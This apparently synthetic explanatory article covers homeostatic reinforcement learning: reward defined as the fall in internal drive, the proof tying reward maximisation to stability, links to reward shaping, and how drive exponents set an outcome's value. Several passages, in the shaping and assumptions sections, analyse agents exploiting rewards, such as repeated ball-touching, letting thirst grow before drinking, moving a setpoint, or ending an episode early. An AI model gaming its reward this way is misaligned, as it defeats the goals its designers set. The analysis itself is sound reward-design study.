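# Homeostatic reinforcement learning: reward as the reduction of internal deficits

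## Setpoints, drives and reward: the background

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of motivation in which reward is the reduction of an internal deficit. A drink rewards a thirsty animal because it reduces the animal's shortage of water, so the same drink has little or no reward value for an animal that has just drunk its fill. Keramati and Gutkin gave the theory its mathematical form in 2011 in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, which combined two lines of research that had developed largely separately. One was physiological research on how bodies keep their temperature, water and fuel steady. The other was reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science with roots in the psychology of animal learning. Their 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, restated the theory at greater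 length and applied it to a series of animal experiments.

### Homeostasis and drive

Someone who works in the sun loses water as sweat. Their blood becomes more concentrated, so their kidneys retain water and they get thirsty and drink until the concentration is near its usual level again. The American physiologist Walter Cannon named this kind of stability homeostasis. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the mechanism Cannon had in mind as negative feedback, in which compensating reactions push a vital quantity back when it leaves the range in which the animal can live.

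The current values of the regulated quantities, such as water, sodium, energy and temperature, make up the internal state, H. Each quantity has a setpoint, which is the system's ideal value for it, and the setpoints together form H*. A quantity's deviation, x, is its distance from its setpoint. Drive, D, is a single number that represents the total deviation. It is zero when every quantity is at its setpoint and rises as the internal state moves away from H*.

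The word "setpoint" suggests a number stored in the brain, like the setting on a thermostat, and some researchers doubt that any such number exists. On their "settling point" view, a quantity such as body weight stays stable because opposing processes balance at that level. Keramati and Gutkin reply that an energy function with its minimum at the balance point describes such a system equally well, and that this function plays the part of drive. The setpoint then describes where the body comes to rest. How the body gets there remains a question for physiology, and the mathematics is the same whether or not the brain stores a target number.

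Clark Hull, an American psychologist, made drive the centre of a general theory of behaviour in 1943. He proposed that a physiological deficit, or "tissue need", produces a drive, which energizes behaviour. Behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely to recur, so drive reduction is the reward. As *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* sets out, Hull calculated the strength of a response by multiplying the strength of a habit, built up by past drive reduction, by the present drive. A rat that has a well-practised route to food but isn't hungry should therefore stay put, because its drive is zero. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, notes that theorists typically conceived of drive as an unpleasant state that goads the animal until it gets rid of it, and that drive and drive reduction dominated thinking about motivation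 from 1900 to the 1970s.

The theory lost that position because of several findings. Some contradicted the idea that drive is an all-purpose source of energy. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, hunger and thirst prompt particular kinds of behaviour suited to the need rather than increasing activity in general. Three other objections challenged the claim that drive reduction is what makes an outcome rewarding, and Keramati and Gutkin set out to answer these three.

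Animals eat and drink before any measurable deficit appears, secrete insulin before a meal begins, and can learn to shiver at a signal that cold is coming. A theory in which deficits trigger behaviour cannot explain these responses, because no deficit exists yet. Some of them also push the body away from its setpoint for a time, which ought to be punishing on Hull's account.

Money and signals reinforce behaviour although they reduce no drive. For example, a light that regularly comes on before food will strengthen whatever response turns it on. Hull called this secondary reinforcement, in which a neutral stimulus that often accompanies a primary reward acquires some of the reward's power to reinforce. Critics object that this names the effect without explaining how value passes from the food to the light, or how much of it does.

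Food that bypasses the mouth often fails to reward. Food injected into a vein reduces the need for energy just as eating does, so by Hull's principle an animal should work for it. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but rats that received the milk through a tube into the stomach showed no motivation to run even after several trials. Results for stomach feeding are less uniform than those for feeding into a vein, since Keramati and Gutkin report that stomach feeding fails to motivate only in some cases. Even so, any case in which feeding reduces the deficit without motivating the animal to repeat it is a problem for a theory that equates reward with reducing the deficit.

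### Reinforcement learning

While psychologists were giving up on drive, computer scientists and engineers took another idea from animal experiments, that actions with good consequences become more frequent, and developed it into a family of algorithms called reinforcement learning. These algorithms learn by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score that measures how well the learner is doing but doesn't identify what it should have done.

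Suppose that a rat stands in a corridor, with a chamber at the far end that contains a water spout. The state is the situation that the learner is in, here "corridor" or "chamber". An action is something it can do there, such as walk on, turn back or drink. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. Reward is the number that follows each step; let it be 5 for a drink and 0 for everything else. The learner's aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total of future reward, and in most versions a delayed reward counts for less than an immediate one. The discount factor, gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The value V of a state is then the expected sum

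V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the present step, r₁ that of the next, and so on. If γ is 0.9 and the trial ends with the drink, the chamber is worth 5 and the corridor, one step further back, is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

The rat does not know these values at the outset, and the walk along the corridor earns nothing by itself. Temporal-difference learning is a way to discover that the walk was nonetheless worth making. After each step the learner compares what it had expected with what it got plus what it now expects. The difference is the prediction error:

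δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner has left and s′ is the one it has reached. The learner then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new one, to V(s) + αδ, where α is called the learning rate. Suppose the rat has already learned that the chamber is worth 5 but still values the corridor at 0, and α is 0.2. It walks into the chamber and receives no reward on the way. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of the corridor rises from 0 to 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. On the next run the error is 3.6 and the value rises to 1.62. The value keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps towards 4.5, where the error is zero and learning stops.

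The corridor has become valuable even though it never contained water. Hull had a name for this transfer of value but could not compute it. Barto points out that these methods parallel secondary reinforcement, because a rise in predicted reward itself acts as a reward.

Q-learning, a widely used variant, keeps a separate value for each action in each state, and uses the value of the best next action where the formula above has V(s′). *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives its formula. Like temporal-difference methods generally, Q-learning is model-free, which means it stores values learned from experience but keeps no record of why an action was good. A model-based learner learns which state follows from each action and what reward comes with it, and works out values from this knowledge when it has to choose. If the rat finds the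 spout dry, a model-based learner can infer at once that the corridor is no longer worth running, while a model-free learner has to run it again and let new prediction errors lower the old value. Psychologists connect model-free learning with habits and model-based learning with deliberate, goal-directed action.

Temporal-difference learning is appealing partly because it resembles what the brain seems to do. Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists have held that dopamine cells in the midbrain broadcast the prediction error, δ. These cells send their fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain where, on this proposal, the brain stores links between situations and responses. The relevant signal is phasic, meaning that it consists of brief changes in firing rather than the slow background level. An unexpected drink should produce a burst of firing (positive δ), a fully expected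 drink should produce no change (zero δ), and the absence of an expected drink should produce a dip (negative δ).

### Two half-theories

The two traditions have complementary gaps. Regulation theory can predict that a dehydrated animal will want water, but it does not explain how the animal gets from wanting to drinking. A rat, for example, may first have to find out which of several corridors leads to the spout. Keramati and Gutkin object that the traditional theory simply assumes the animal knows how to translate its deficits into suitable behaviour.

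Reinforcement learning covers that ground, but someone has to supply the reward values. In the corridor example, the reward of 5 for a drink was an assumption. Barto grants that the framework takes the reward signal "as a given", and he regards this as a strength because it let researchers develop the mathematics without a theory of where rewards come from and use the same algorithms on very different problems. That seems right for an engineer, who chooses the reward. But taking reward as given makes explanations of animal behaviour circular, since behaviourists defined reward as what animals seek and then explained what animals do by saying that they seek reward. It also doesn't explain why water should matter more to a thirsty rat than to a sated one.

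Diagrams of reinforcement learning place the source of reward in the agent's "environment". Barto points out that the "agent" is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, so its environment includes everything else, even the rest of the animal's own nervous system. Reward therefore need not be an external object like a food pellet. A signal computed from the state of the body can serve as reward without any change to the framework.

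### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin close the gap with one definition. Let K be the outcome of an event, that is, the change that it makes to the internal state. The reward is drive before the event minus drive after it:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If water is the only need, drive can be defined as the square of the deviation from the setpoint, D = x², which is one of the simple formulas the theory allows. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and takes a drink worth 1 unit. Its drive falls from 3² = 9 to 2² = 4, so the reward is 9 − 4 = 5, which explains the reward of 5 in the corridor example. A second identical drink reduces the deviation from 2 to 1 and gives a reward of only 3. An event that increases the deviation has a negative reward. If an animal already at its setpoint takes in one more unit, its drive rises from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1.

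The resulting number is used as r in the temporal-difference formula. The algorithm stays the same, but the learner's description of its situation has to include its internal needs. Because the reward for drinking depends on thirst, "in the corridor and thirsty" and "in the corridor and sated" have to count as different states. With many needs, each at many possible levels, the number of combinations grows very quickly, and Keramati and Gutkin concede that plain learning over all of them becomes practically impossible.

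The original model also simplifies time by changing the internal state only when the agent acts, so an agent that reached its setpoint could stay there forever by doing nothing. Real bodies use up water and fuel continuously. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) identify this as a main shortcoming and rebuild the model in continuous time, with an internal state that drifts unless the agent keeps correcting it. They still define reward as a fall in drive.

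### Earlier attempts

Researchers had fed Hull's drives to learning algorithms before 2011. In the late 1990s Gadanho and Hallam gave a learning robot internal variables. As Moerland and colleagues describe them, hunger rose while the robot lacked resources, pain rose when it bumped into things, restlessness rose when it made no progress, and temperature rose with heavy use of the motors. Cañamero had built agents with internal needs slightly earlier, outside reinforcement learning. The approach appealed to engineers because a robot with several needs switches between goals on its own as one need becomes more pressing than another.

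Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, went further and represented all of a robot's goals, including conflicting ones, as drives on a comparable scale. Their reward was a weighted sum of the drives. The weights could change over the robot's lifetime, so a resource that proved hard to find gained priority before the shortage became acute. Laurencon and colleagues leave such weights out of their model, partly because theoretical results are easier to obtain without them. Their agent instead learns how plentiful each resource is by exploring.

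Other models multiplied a fixed reward by the current level of deprivation, so food was worth twice as much to an animal that was twice as hungry. Keramati and Gutkin show that this rule is a straight-line approximation to their own. With D = x² and a deviation of 3, drive initially falls at a rate of 6 per unit of water, so the approximation gives a reward of 6 for a 1-unit drink, while the exact reward is 5. The difference hardly matters for small drinks but grows with drink size. For a 6-unit drink, the approximation gives 36, but the exact reward is zero because the animal would end 3 units above its setpoint, with the same drive as before. An experimenter could tell the two rules apart by offering a slightly deprived animal larger and larger portions and testing whether their value keeps rising or starts to fall.

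Keramati and Gutkin's learning algorithm differs little from those of these predecessors. They defined reward as the reduction in a single measure of distance from the setpoint across all needs. This let them prove that when an agent discounts the future, maximizing this reward also minimizes the discounted sum of its deviations from the setpoint.

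## Why maximizing this reward minimizes deviation

Keramati and Gutkin's proof takes a few lines of algebra. For an agent that starts away from its setpoint and eventually reaches it, the proof relates the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects to the discounted sum of its drives along the way.

### The proof

Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, D₂ for the drive after two, and so on until the agent reaches the setpoint, where drive is zero. The reward for each step is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so the discounted total reward, R, is

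R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

The discounted total of the later drives, S, is

S = D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice in R, once at the end of a step and once at the start of the next. D₁ appears as −D₁ and then as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears as −γD₂ and then as +γ²D₂, which make −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms gives

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …) = D₀ − (1 − γ)S

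No policy can change D₀, because the agent starts with it. If γ is below 1, then 1 − γ is positive, so of any two policies, the one with the larger R has the smaller S. When outcomes depend on chance, the same holds for the averages of R and S, because R is a linear function of S.

Take an animal that is 4 units short of water, with D = x² and γ = 0.9. It could drink 2 units immediately and 2 more at the next step, so that its deviations are 4, 2, 0, 0. It could wait one step and then do the same. Or it could cross a desert to a large spring, with its deviation rising to 10 before it drinks until it has no deficit.

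| Deviations | Drives | S (γ = 0.9) | R (γ = 0.9) | R (γ = 0.99) | R (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 16, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 15.6 | 15.96 | 16 |
| 4, 4, 2, 0 | 16, 16, 4, 0 | 19.6 | 14.04 | 15.80 | 16 |
| 4, 10, 0, 0 | 16, 100, 0, 0 | 100 | 6 | 15 | 16 |

The direct path brings rewards of 12 and 4, for a discounted total of 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. The formula gives the same total, 16 − 0.1 × 4. On the desert path, the animal first loses 84 and then gains 100, which the delay reduces to 90, so its total is 6.

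The result also holds in continuous time. Laurencon and colleagues defined reward as the rate at which drive falls and showed that total reward equals D₀ + ln(γ)J, where J is the agent's discounted drive summed over its remaining life. For γ = 0.9, ln(γ) is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the step-by-step version. Their version also corrects the treatment of delay by discounting according to elapsed time. In the original model, γ applies once per action, so discounting depends on the order of actions, however much time passes between them.

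The algebra assumes almost nothing about drive except that it is zero at the end, so D could be the square of a deviation, a more elaborate function of many needs, or a measure of how improbable the animal's state is. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also considers a drive that counts only deficits, under which an overfed agent gains nothing by reducing its surplus. The paper derives Keramati and Gutkin's reward in the opposite direction, starting with the goal of regulating the internal state and finding the reward that turns this goal into a standard reinforcement learning problem.

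The theorem shows that an algorithm built to collect reward can act as a regulator, provided that it receives this reward and learns well. It can't be evidence that animals defend setpoints, because the same proof would work for any quantity put in place of D. A reviewer of the 2014 paper made a similar point, that the result follows from how the theory defines drive, and Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding "Within this framework" to their abstract.

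### What discounting does

When γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and R = D₀ for every path that ends at the setpoint. The desert crossing then doesn't lower R, because the relief at the end fully offsets the earlier loss. With discounting, the crossing does lower R, because the relief comes later than the loss and so counts for less. At γ = 0.99 it lowers R by only 1, so a learner with even slightly noisy value estimates might not detect the difference.

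Keramati and Gutkin explain this with a walk over a hill, in which height stands for drive. Without discounting, the summed changes in height, which correspond to rewards, depend only on where the walk begins and ends. Keramati and Gutkin mistakenly write this of the summed height itself. A walker who spends an hour on the ridge has a greater summed height than one who spends it in the valley, with or without discounting. In the table, the undiscounted later drives still add up to 4, 20 and 100, but the undiscounted total reward no longer reflects the difference.

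Keramati and Gutkin use the theorem to explain why animals discount future rewards. They argue that without discounting, reward-seeking would not keep an animal's body stable. This argument holds only if reward is a change in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive after every step, its undiscounted totals for the three paths would be −4, −20 and −100, and it would avoid the desert without any discounting. So explaining discounting this way first requires explaining why evolution would reward changes in drive rather than penalize its level.

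Keramati and Gutkin argue that discounting keeps an animal from letting its temperature rise to 45°C and then collecting the reward for returning to 37°C. One of the paper's reviewers objected that an animal at 45°C can never return, so the problem exists only within the theory. The reviewer thought it more likely that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew their claim to have the only possible explanation for discounting, but said that they had found no other formal one. Uncertainty provides a simple formal explanation that needs no theory of drives. If there is a 10% chance at each step that an expected reward will disappear, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 of its full value and a reward two steps away is worth 0.81, which is discounting with γ = 0.9.

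Keramati and Gutkin also answered the reviewer with simulations of agents that began with no knowledge of which states were dangerous. The agents started 30 units from the setpoint and moved one unit up or down in each trial. One agent ran for a million trials without deviating by more than 40 units. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. Deviations stayed limited because an untrained agent moves at random, so it is unlikely to take many steps in the same direction, and because each step outward is punished, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it. These results are somewhat reassuring, but no deviation in the simulation could kill an agent, and an agent that goes from 30 to 61 has doubled its deviation. The simulations also weaken the case for discounting, because the agents stayed within bounds even with γ set to 1.

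The theorem doesn't extend to every kind of discounting either, although Keramati and Gutkin say it does. Their example is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Suppose the successive weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and drive is the square of the deviation. An animal whose deviations are 4, 2, 0, 0 earns 12 + 4/2 = 14. One that recovers at once but relapses, with deviations 4, 0, 3, 0, earns 16 − 9/2 + 9/3 = 14.5. The discounted sum of later drives is 4 for the first path and 4.5 for the second, so the path with more reward also has more discounted drive. The proof requires each step of delay to remove the same fraction of value. With hyperbolic weights, an increase in drive still subtracts more reward than the later decrease that undoes it adds, but maximizing reward and minimizing discounted drive can require different policies.

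Even with ordinary discounting, the agent minimizes *discounted* deviation, which is not always good for it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, use fever as an example of a worthwhile temporary deviation. A rise in temperature takes the body away from one setpoint but helps to restore the immune system to another. Suppose an infection keeps total drive at 4 indefinitely, while a fever would raise it to 9 for one step and then bring it to zero. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, because drive never changes. The fever gives a total discounted reward of −5 + 9γ, which is 3.1 if γ is 0.9 but −0.5 if γ is 0.5. An agent with the lower γ therefore stays ill forever. This choice is optimal under the theorem, because the agent's discounted later drives add up to 8 without the fever and 9 with it.

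### The link to reward shaping

Engineers had studied rewards of a very similar form in the 1990s, for a different purpose. A robot rewarded only for scoring goals may take a long time to score its first one by accident, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can teach the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win.

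*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures in reward shaping to bonuses that were not based on a potential. A potential, Φ, is a number the designer assigns to each state to indicate how promising it is. A bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′ adds the same constant to the total reward of every policy, so the best policy remains the best.

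A designer who wanted to guide an agent towards low drive could use minus the drive as the potential. The bonus for a step would then be the drive before it minus γ times the drive after it, and the discounted total would be

(D₀ − γD₁) + γ(D₁ − γD₂) + γ²(D₂ − γD₃) + … = D₀

Every term after D₀ cancels, so the direct path and the desert crossing would both earn 16 at γ = 0.9, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

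Keramati and Gutkin's reward is the same except that the γ is missing:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

The homeostatic reward is therefore a shaping bonus plus a small penalty for the drive at the end of each step. The bonus adds up to D₀ under every policy, so maximizing the reward means minimizing the total penalty. In the desert, the total penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which accounts for the fall from 16 to 6. If γ is 1, the penalty is zero, and an agent with no other source of reward has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

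The bonus may still help the agent learn. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, when a learner stores a separate value for every state, adding a shaping bonus is equivalent to initializing those values to Φ. For a homeostatic agent, this is like starting with the belief that the higher a state's drive, the worse the state is. Without the bonus, the agent would have to learn this from penalties that are each only a tenth of the drive when γ is 0.9. Experiments fit this account. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of defining the reward and found that the difference in drive performed best.

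The penalty also means that adding a homeostatic reward to a task may change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, without further assumptions about the task, this is true of any bonus that isn't based on a potential. A designer wants this change if the task is to keep the body stable. If the task is to get through a maze, the added reward could make a different route optimal, or make it better not to finish.

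Like the bonus for touching the ball, a reward for reducing drive can be exploited if the rule ignores increases. An agent at its setpoint could let its deviation grow to 2, drink, collect a reward of 4, and repeat the cycle for unlimited reward. Under the same rule, crossing the desert would earn 90 and the direct path only 15.6, so a thirsty agent would gain more reward by getting much thirstier before drinking. Keramati and Gutkin's rule removes this incentive by penalizing increases in drive at the same rate as it rewards reductions. Each round trip from 0 to 2 and back then earns −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4.

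### What the proof takes for granted

The reward must penalize every increase in drive, including those the agent did not cause. Suppose drive is the square of the water deficit, the discount factor is 0.9, and an animal loses 1 unit of water per step but is rewarded only for the fall in drive when it drinks. If it drinks 1 unit after every step, its total discounted reward over three steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it waits until the third step and drinks 3 units, its reward is 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, so it would learn to put off drinking. Laurencon and colleagues avoid this by defining reward as the rate of fall in drive at every moment, so water loss reduces the reward.

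A moving setpoint can create the same loophole. Keramati and Gutkin assume that setpoints are fixed, and suggest that letting them adapt to experience might explain drug tolerance and addiction. The proof still holds with a moving setpoint if the drive before each step uses the old setpoint and the drive after it uses the new one, because neighbouring terms still cancel. Similarly, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes work on shaping by Devlin and Kudenko that allows the potential to change over time. The loophole appears if the rule measures both drives from the current setpoint. If an agent's setpoint then rises by 2 units, its drive goes from 0 to 4 with no negative reward, and it receives a reward of 4 by drinking. When the setpoint falls back, its drive rises to 4 again with no negative reward, and it receives another 4 by losing the water.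 An agent that could influence its own setpoint could repeat this cycle forever.

The proof also uses the true effect of each outcome, but animals often have to judge a drink before they absorb it. Keramati and Gutkin accept that the result holds only if these judgements are unbiased, meaning right on average. Even unbiased judgements aren't quite enough when drive is a nonlinear function of the deficit. Suppose drive is the square of the deficit, and an animal 3 units short of water takes a 1-unit drink that it is equally likely to judge as 0 or 2 units. The judgement is right on average, but the two possible rewards are 0 and 8, which average 4, whereas the true reward is 5. An animal that computed reward in this way would undervalue drinks whose effects were hard to judge.

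Finally, the agent has to know its internal state. If its sense of hydration always reads 1 unit too high, it will stop drinking 1 unit short of its setpoint. It will have maximized its reward and minimized the deviation it can detect, consistent with the theorem. Keramati and Gutkin leave noisy perception of the internal state to future work and suggest that it could be relevant to anorexia nervosa.

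### When the path ends somewhere else

Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the setpoint. Animals die in other states, and simulations often stop after a fixed number of steps. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the version for an episode that ends after n steps with any drive at all:

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Dₙ₋₁) − γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ

The middle part is the same as before. The final drive, Dₙ, has its own term because no later step starts from it and adds part of it back. It therefore counts in full rather than at the reduced rate of 1 − γ.

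If the agent lived on and its drive stayed at Dₙ for ever, the per-step penalties from then on would total (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ × (1 + γ + γ² + …). The series sums to 1/(1 − γ), so the total is γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ, which is the final term in the formula. An episode that ends at a given drive therefore scores the same as one in which the agent stays at that drive for ever. The scores match because the agent receives no further reward in either case.

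The consequence seems reasonable for an animal dying of thirst, because its drive is high and the formula treats death as an endless continuation of that thirst. But if a predator kills an animal that has just drunk its fill and is at its setpoint, the animal's total reward is the same as if it had lived on in perfect balance.

Real bodies can't stay in perfect balance, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a living agent's deviation alternates between 0 and 1 as it loses water and drinks. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future reward from the setpoint is −1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + …, or about −0.53, while dying at once would give it 0. An agent that knew this and could end its own episode would do so. A designer can prevent this by adding a separate penalty for death or by giving death a very high drive, but either one is an addition to the theory, because the theorem concerns only stability,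 which in this sense doesn't require survival.

If the agent lives indefinitely and its drive stays bounded, the final term approaches zero, because γⁿ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero as n grows. The equivalence then holds even if the agent never reaches its setpoint.

Metoyer's formula also limits total reward. Drive is never negative, so both amounts subtracted from D₀ are zero or more, and R can never exceed D₀. This is true for every policy, any episode length and any γ up to and including 1. An animal that starts 4 units short of water can never receive more than 16 in total. If γ is below 1, it can receive the full 16 only by returning to its setpoint in a single step and staying there. In Metoyer's experiments, where simulated agents had three needs that each started at 0.5 and drive was the sum of their squares, the limit was 0.75. An ordinary reward has no such built-in limit. An agent that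 receives 1 at every step forever has a total of 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

The cap limits the total reward but not any single reward, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that a learning algorithm won't pursue a large reward for relieving a deficit. The animal that crosses the desert loses 84 on the way, then receives a reward of 100 when it drinks, which is more than six times its cap.

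## How the shape of the drive sets the value of an outcome

The equivalence between collecting reward and limiting deviation holds for almost any drive, so it says little about how much a particular meal or drink is worth. That depends on how steeply drive rises with each deviation, and on how several deviations combine. Keramati and Gutkin handle both with one formula, which raises each deviation to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the sum:

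D = (x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each x is the size of a deviation without its sign, so a surplus counts as much as an equal shortage. The exponents n and m are free parameters, which means the theory doesn't fix their values. With n = 4, m = 2 and only hunger (x₁) and thirst (x₂), the formula becomes D = (x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)^(1/2). If the animal isn't thirsty, x₂ is zero and drive is x₁², the square from the earlier examples.

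When n > m > 1 and the animal stays below its setpoint, an outcome that serves one need is worth more if it is larger or the animal is more deprived, and worth less if the animal also has an unrelated need. Its value is also concave in amount, meaning each extra unit adds less than the one before, which makes the animal averse to risk. These four properties depend on different features of the formula, and a drive can have some without the others.

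### Amount, deprivation and risk

Suppose that hunger is the only need and that an animal with deviation x eats k units of food, where k is no greater than x. Its reward is D(x) − D(x − k). A larger k makes D(x − k) smaller and so the reward larger. This holds whenever drive rises with distance from the setpoint, which it does for any positive n and m.

Deprivation increases the value of food only if the drive curve gets steeper further from the setpoint. When drive is the square of the deviation, one unit of food is worth 9 − 4 = 5 at deviation 3 and 16 − 9 = 7 at deviation 4. With a single need, D = x^(n/m), where x is the deviation, and this curve steepens only if n is greater than m. If n equals m, drive equals the deviation, and a unit of food is worth 1 however hungry the animal is.

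The same steepening makes each successive unit worth less. For an animal that starts at deviation 3, the first unit is worth 5, the second 3 and the third 1. If the effort of getting each unit subtracts 2 from its value, the animal will stop after the second, one unit short of its setpoint. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, count satiety, risk aversion and competition between needs among the phenomena that follow from simple constraints on the drive function.

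Risk aversion follows because the second unit is worth less than the first. At a deviation of 3, a sure unit is worth 5. An even chance of 0 or 2 units provides the same amount of food on average, but its reward is either 0 or 8, for an average of 4. The gamble is worth less because it replaces a 50% chance of the first unit, worth 2.5, with a 50% chance of the second, worth 1.5.

Both the deprivation effect and risk aversion therefore rest on one assumption, that drive is convex (its slope increases with deviation). An unmet second need doesn't change this. If c is the sum of the other deviations, each raised to the power n, the second derivative of drive with respect to hunger has the same sign as

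(n − 1)c + (n/m − 1)xⁿ

and both terms are positive when n > m > 1. An animal that valued food more when hungrier but was indifferent to risk in the amount of food would contradict the theory, whatever the values of the exponents.

Keramati and Gutkin also demonstrated risk aversion in a simulation. Their agent could stay in either of two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, one steadily and the other variably. The average supply matched what the agent used, so its internal state stayed near the setpoint, and it learned to prefer the steady compartment. This is a weak test of the condition n > m, because a drive with n = m would produce the same preference near the setpoint. A variable supply pushes the agent sometimes above the setpoint and sometimes below it, and both count as deviations. But with n = m, a hungry animal well below its setpoint would be indifferent between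 the sure unit and the gamble.

Yoshida and colleagues also say that the theory's values agree with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, because the agents are averse to losses as well as risk. The running example partly supports this. At deviation 3, gaining a unit is worth 5 and losing one is worth 9 − 16 = −7, so the loss has a larger effect than the gain. But prospect theory also holds that people typically take risks to avoid a loss, and this agent wouldn't. A sure loss of one unit is worth −7 to it, while an even chance of losing 0 or 2 units is worth −8 on average. Keramati and Gutkin had already noted in 2014 that their drive function doesn't explain this difference in risk-taking between gains and losses.

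### Competition between needs

Suppose the animal at food deviation 3 is also 3 units short of water. Its drive is (81 + 81)^(1/2), or about 12.7, and one unit of food lowers it to (16 + 81)^(1/2), or about 9.8. The food is worth about 2.9, down from 5, although the animal is as hungry as before.

The root causes this fall. Eating the unit always reduces the sum inside the brackets by 81 − 16 = 65. But a square root rises more slowly as the number under it grows, so taking 65 from 162 lowers the root by less than taking 65 from 81. Any m above 1 has this effect. If m is 1, there is no root, and the thirst term cancels because it is the same before and after the meal. Needs therefore don't compete in a plain sum of squares, x₁² + x₂², and a unit of food at deviation 3 is worth 5 at every level of thirst.

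With the drive from the running example, mild thirst barely affects the value of the food. A water deviation of 1 lowers that value only to 4.9, whereas a deviation of 6 lowers it to 0.9. The largest deviation dominates a sum of fourth powers, so relieving a smaller one reduces the drive only slightly.

Keramati and Gutkin compare this pattern to complementary goods in economics, such as cake and coffee, each of which is worth more when the other is available. An animal whose hunger and thirst deviations are both 3 gets a reward of 3.7 for eliminating either one alone and 12.7 for eliminating both, well over the sum of the two separate rewards.

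The experiments cited as evidence of competition found that thirst impaired responses for food, hunger impaired responses for water, and a greater appetite for calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. These findings don't establish that m is greater than 1. Under a plain sum of squares, where m is 1, an animal with a food deviation of 3 and a water deviation of 4 values a unit of water at 7 and a unit of food at 5. The food would be worth 5 however thirsty the animal was, but the animal may still work less for it because it is looking for water.

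The food may also affect both needs. Suppose that digesting a unit of dry food uses half a unit of water. With a plain sum of squares, that food is worth 4.75 to an animal that is 3 units short of food and has enough water, but only 1.75 if the animal is also 3 units short of water. This drop in value looks like competition between the needs, even though they don't interact in the drive. To isolate the effect of the root, an experimenter would have to offer food that leaves hydration unchanged, in a place where the animal has learned there is no water.

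The table compares five choices of exponents. The first three columns of values give the reward for one unit of food, and the last gives the average reward for an even chance of 0 or 2 units at deviation 3 without thirst.

| Drive | Deviation 3 | Deviation 4 | Deviation 3, with thirst of 3 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4, m = 2 (running example) | 5 | 7 | 2.9 | 4 |
| n = 2, m = 1 (sum of squares) | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
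| n = 2, m = 2 (Euclidean distance) | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| n = 1, m = 1 (sum of deviations) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n = 3, m = 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The third row uses ordinary straight-line distance. It produces competition between needs, but when hunger is the only need, it produces no deprivation effect or risk aversion. In the last row, the root is larger than the power, so the drive curve flattens with distance. The animal therefore values food less as it gets hungrier, and it prefers the gamble.

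### Notation and misprints

The published papers label the exponents differently. In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin used n for the power and m for the root, as here, with the condition n > m > 1. Yoshida and colleagues used m for the power, with the condition m > n > 1. Their formula prints the root as r, although the surrounding text refers to n. Both conditions require the power to be greater than the root and the root to be greater than 1.

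The 2011 paper has the same formula as the 2014 paper but gives the condition as m > n > 2. This must be a slip, because that ordering, which is the one in the table's last row, reverses two of the four properties the paper then lists.

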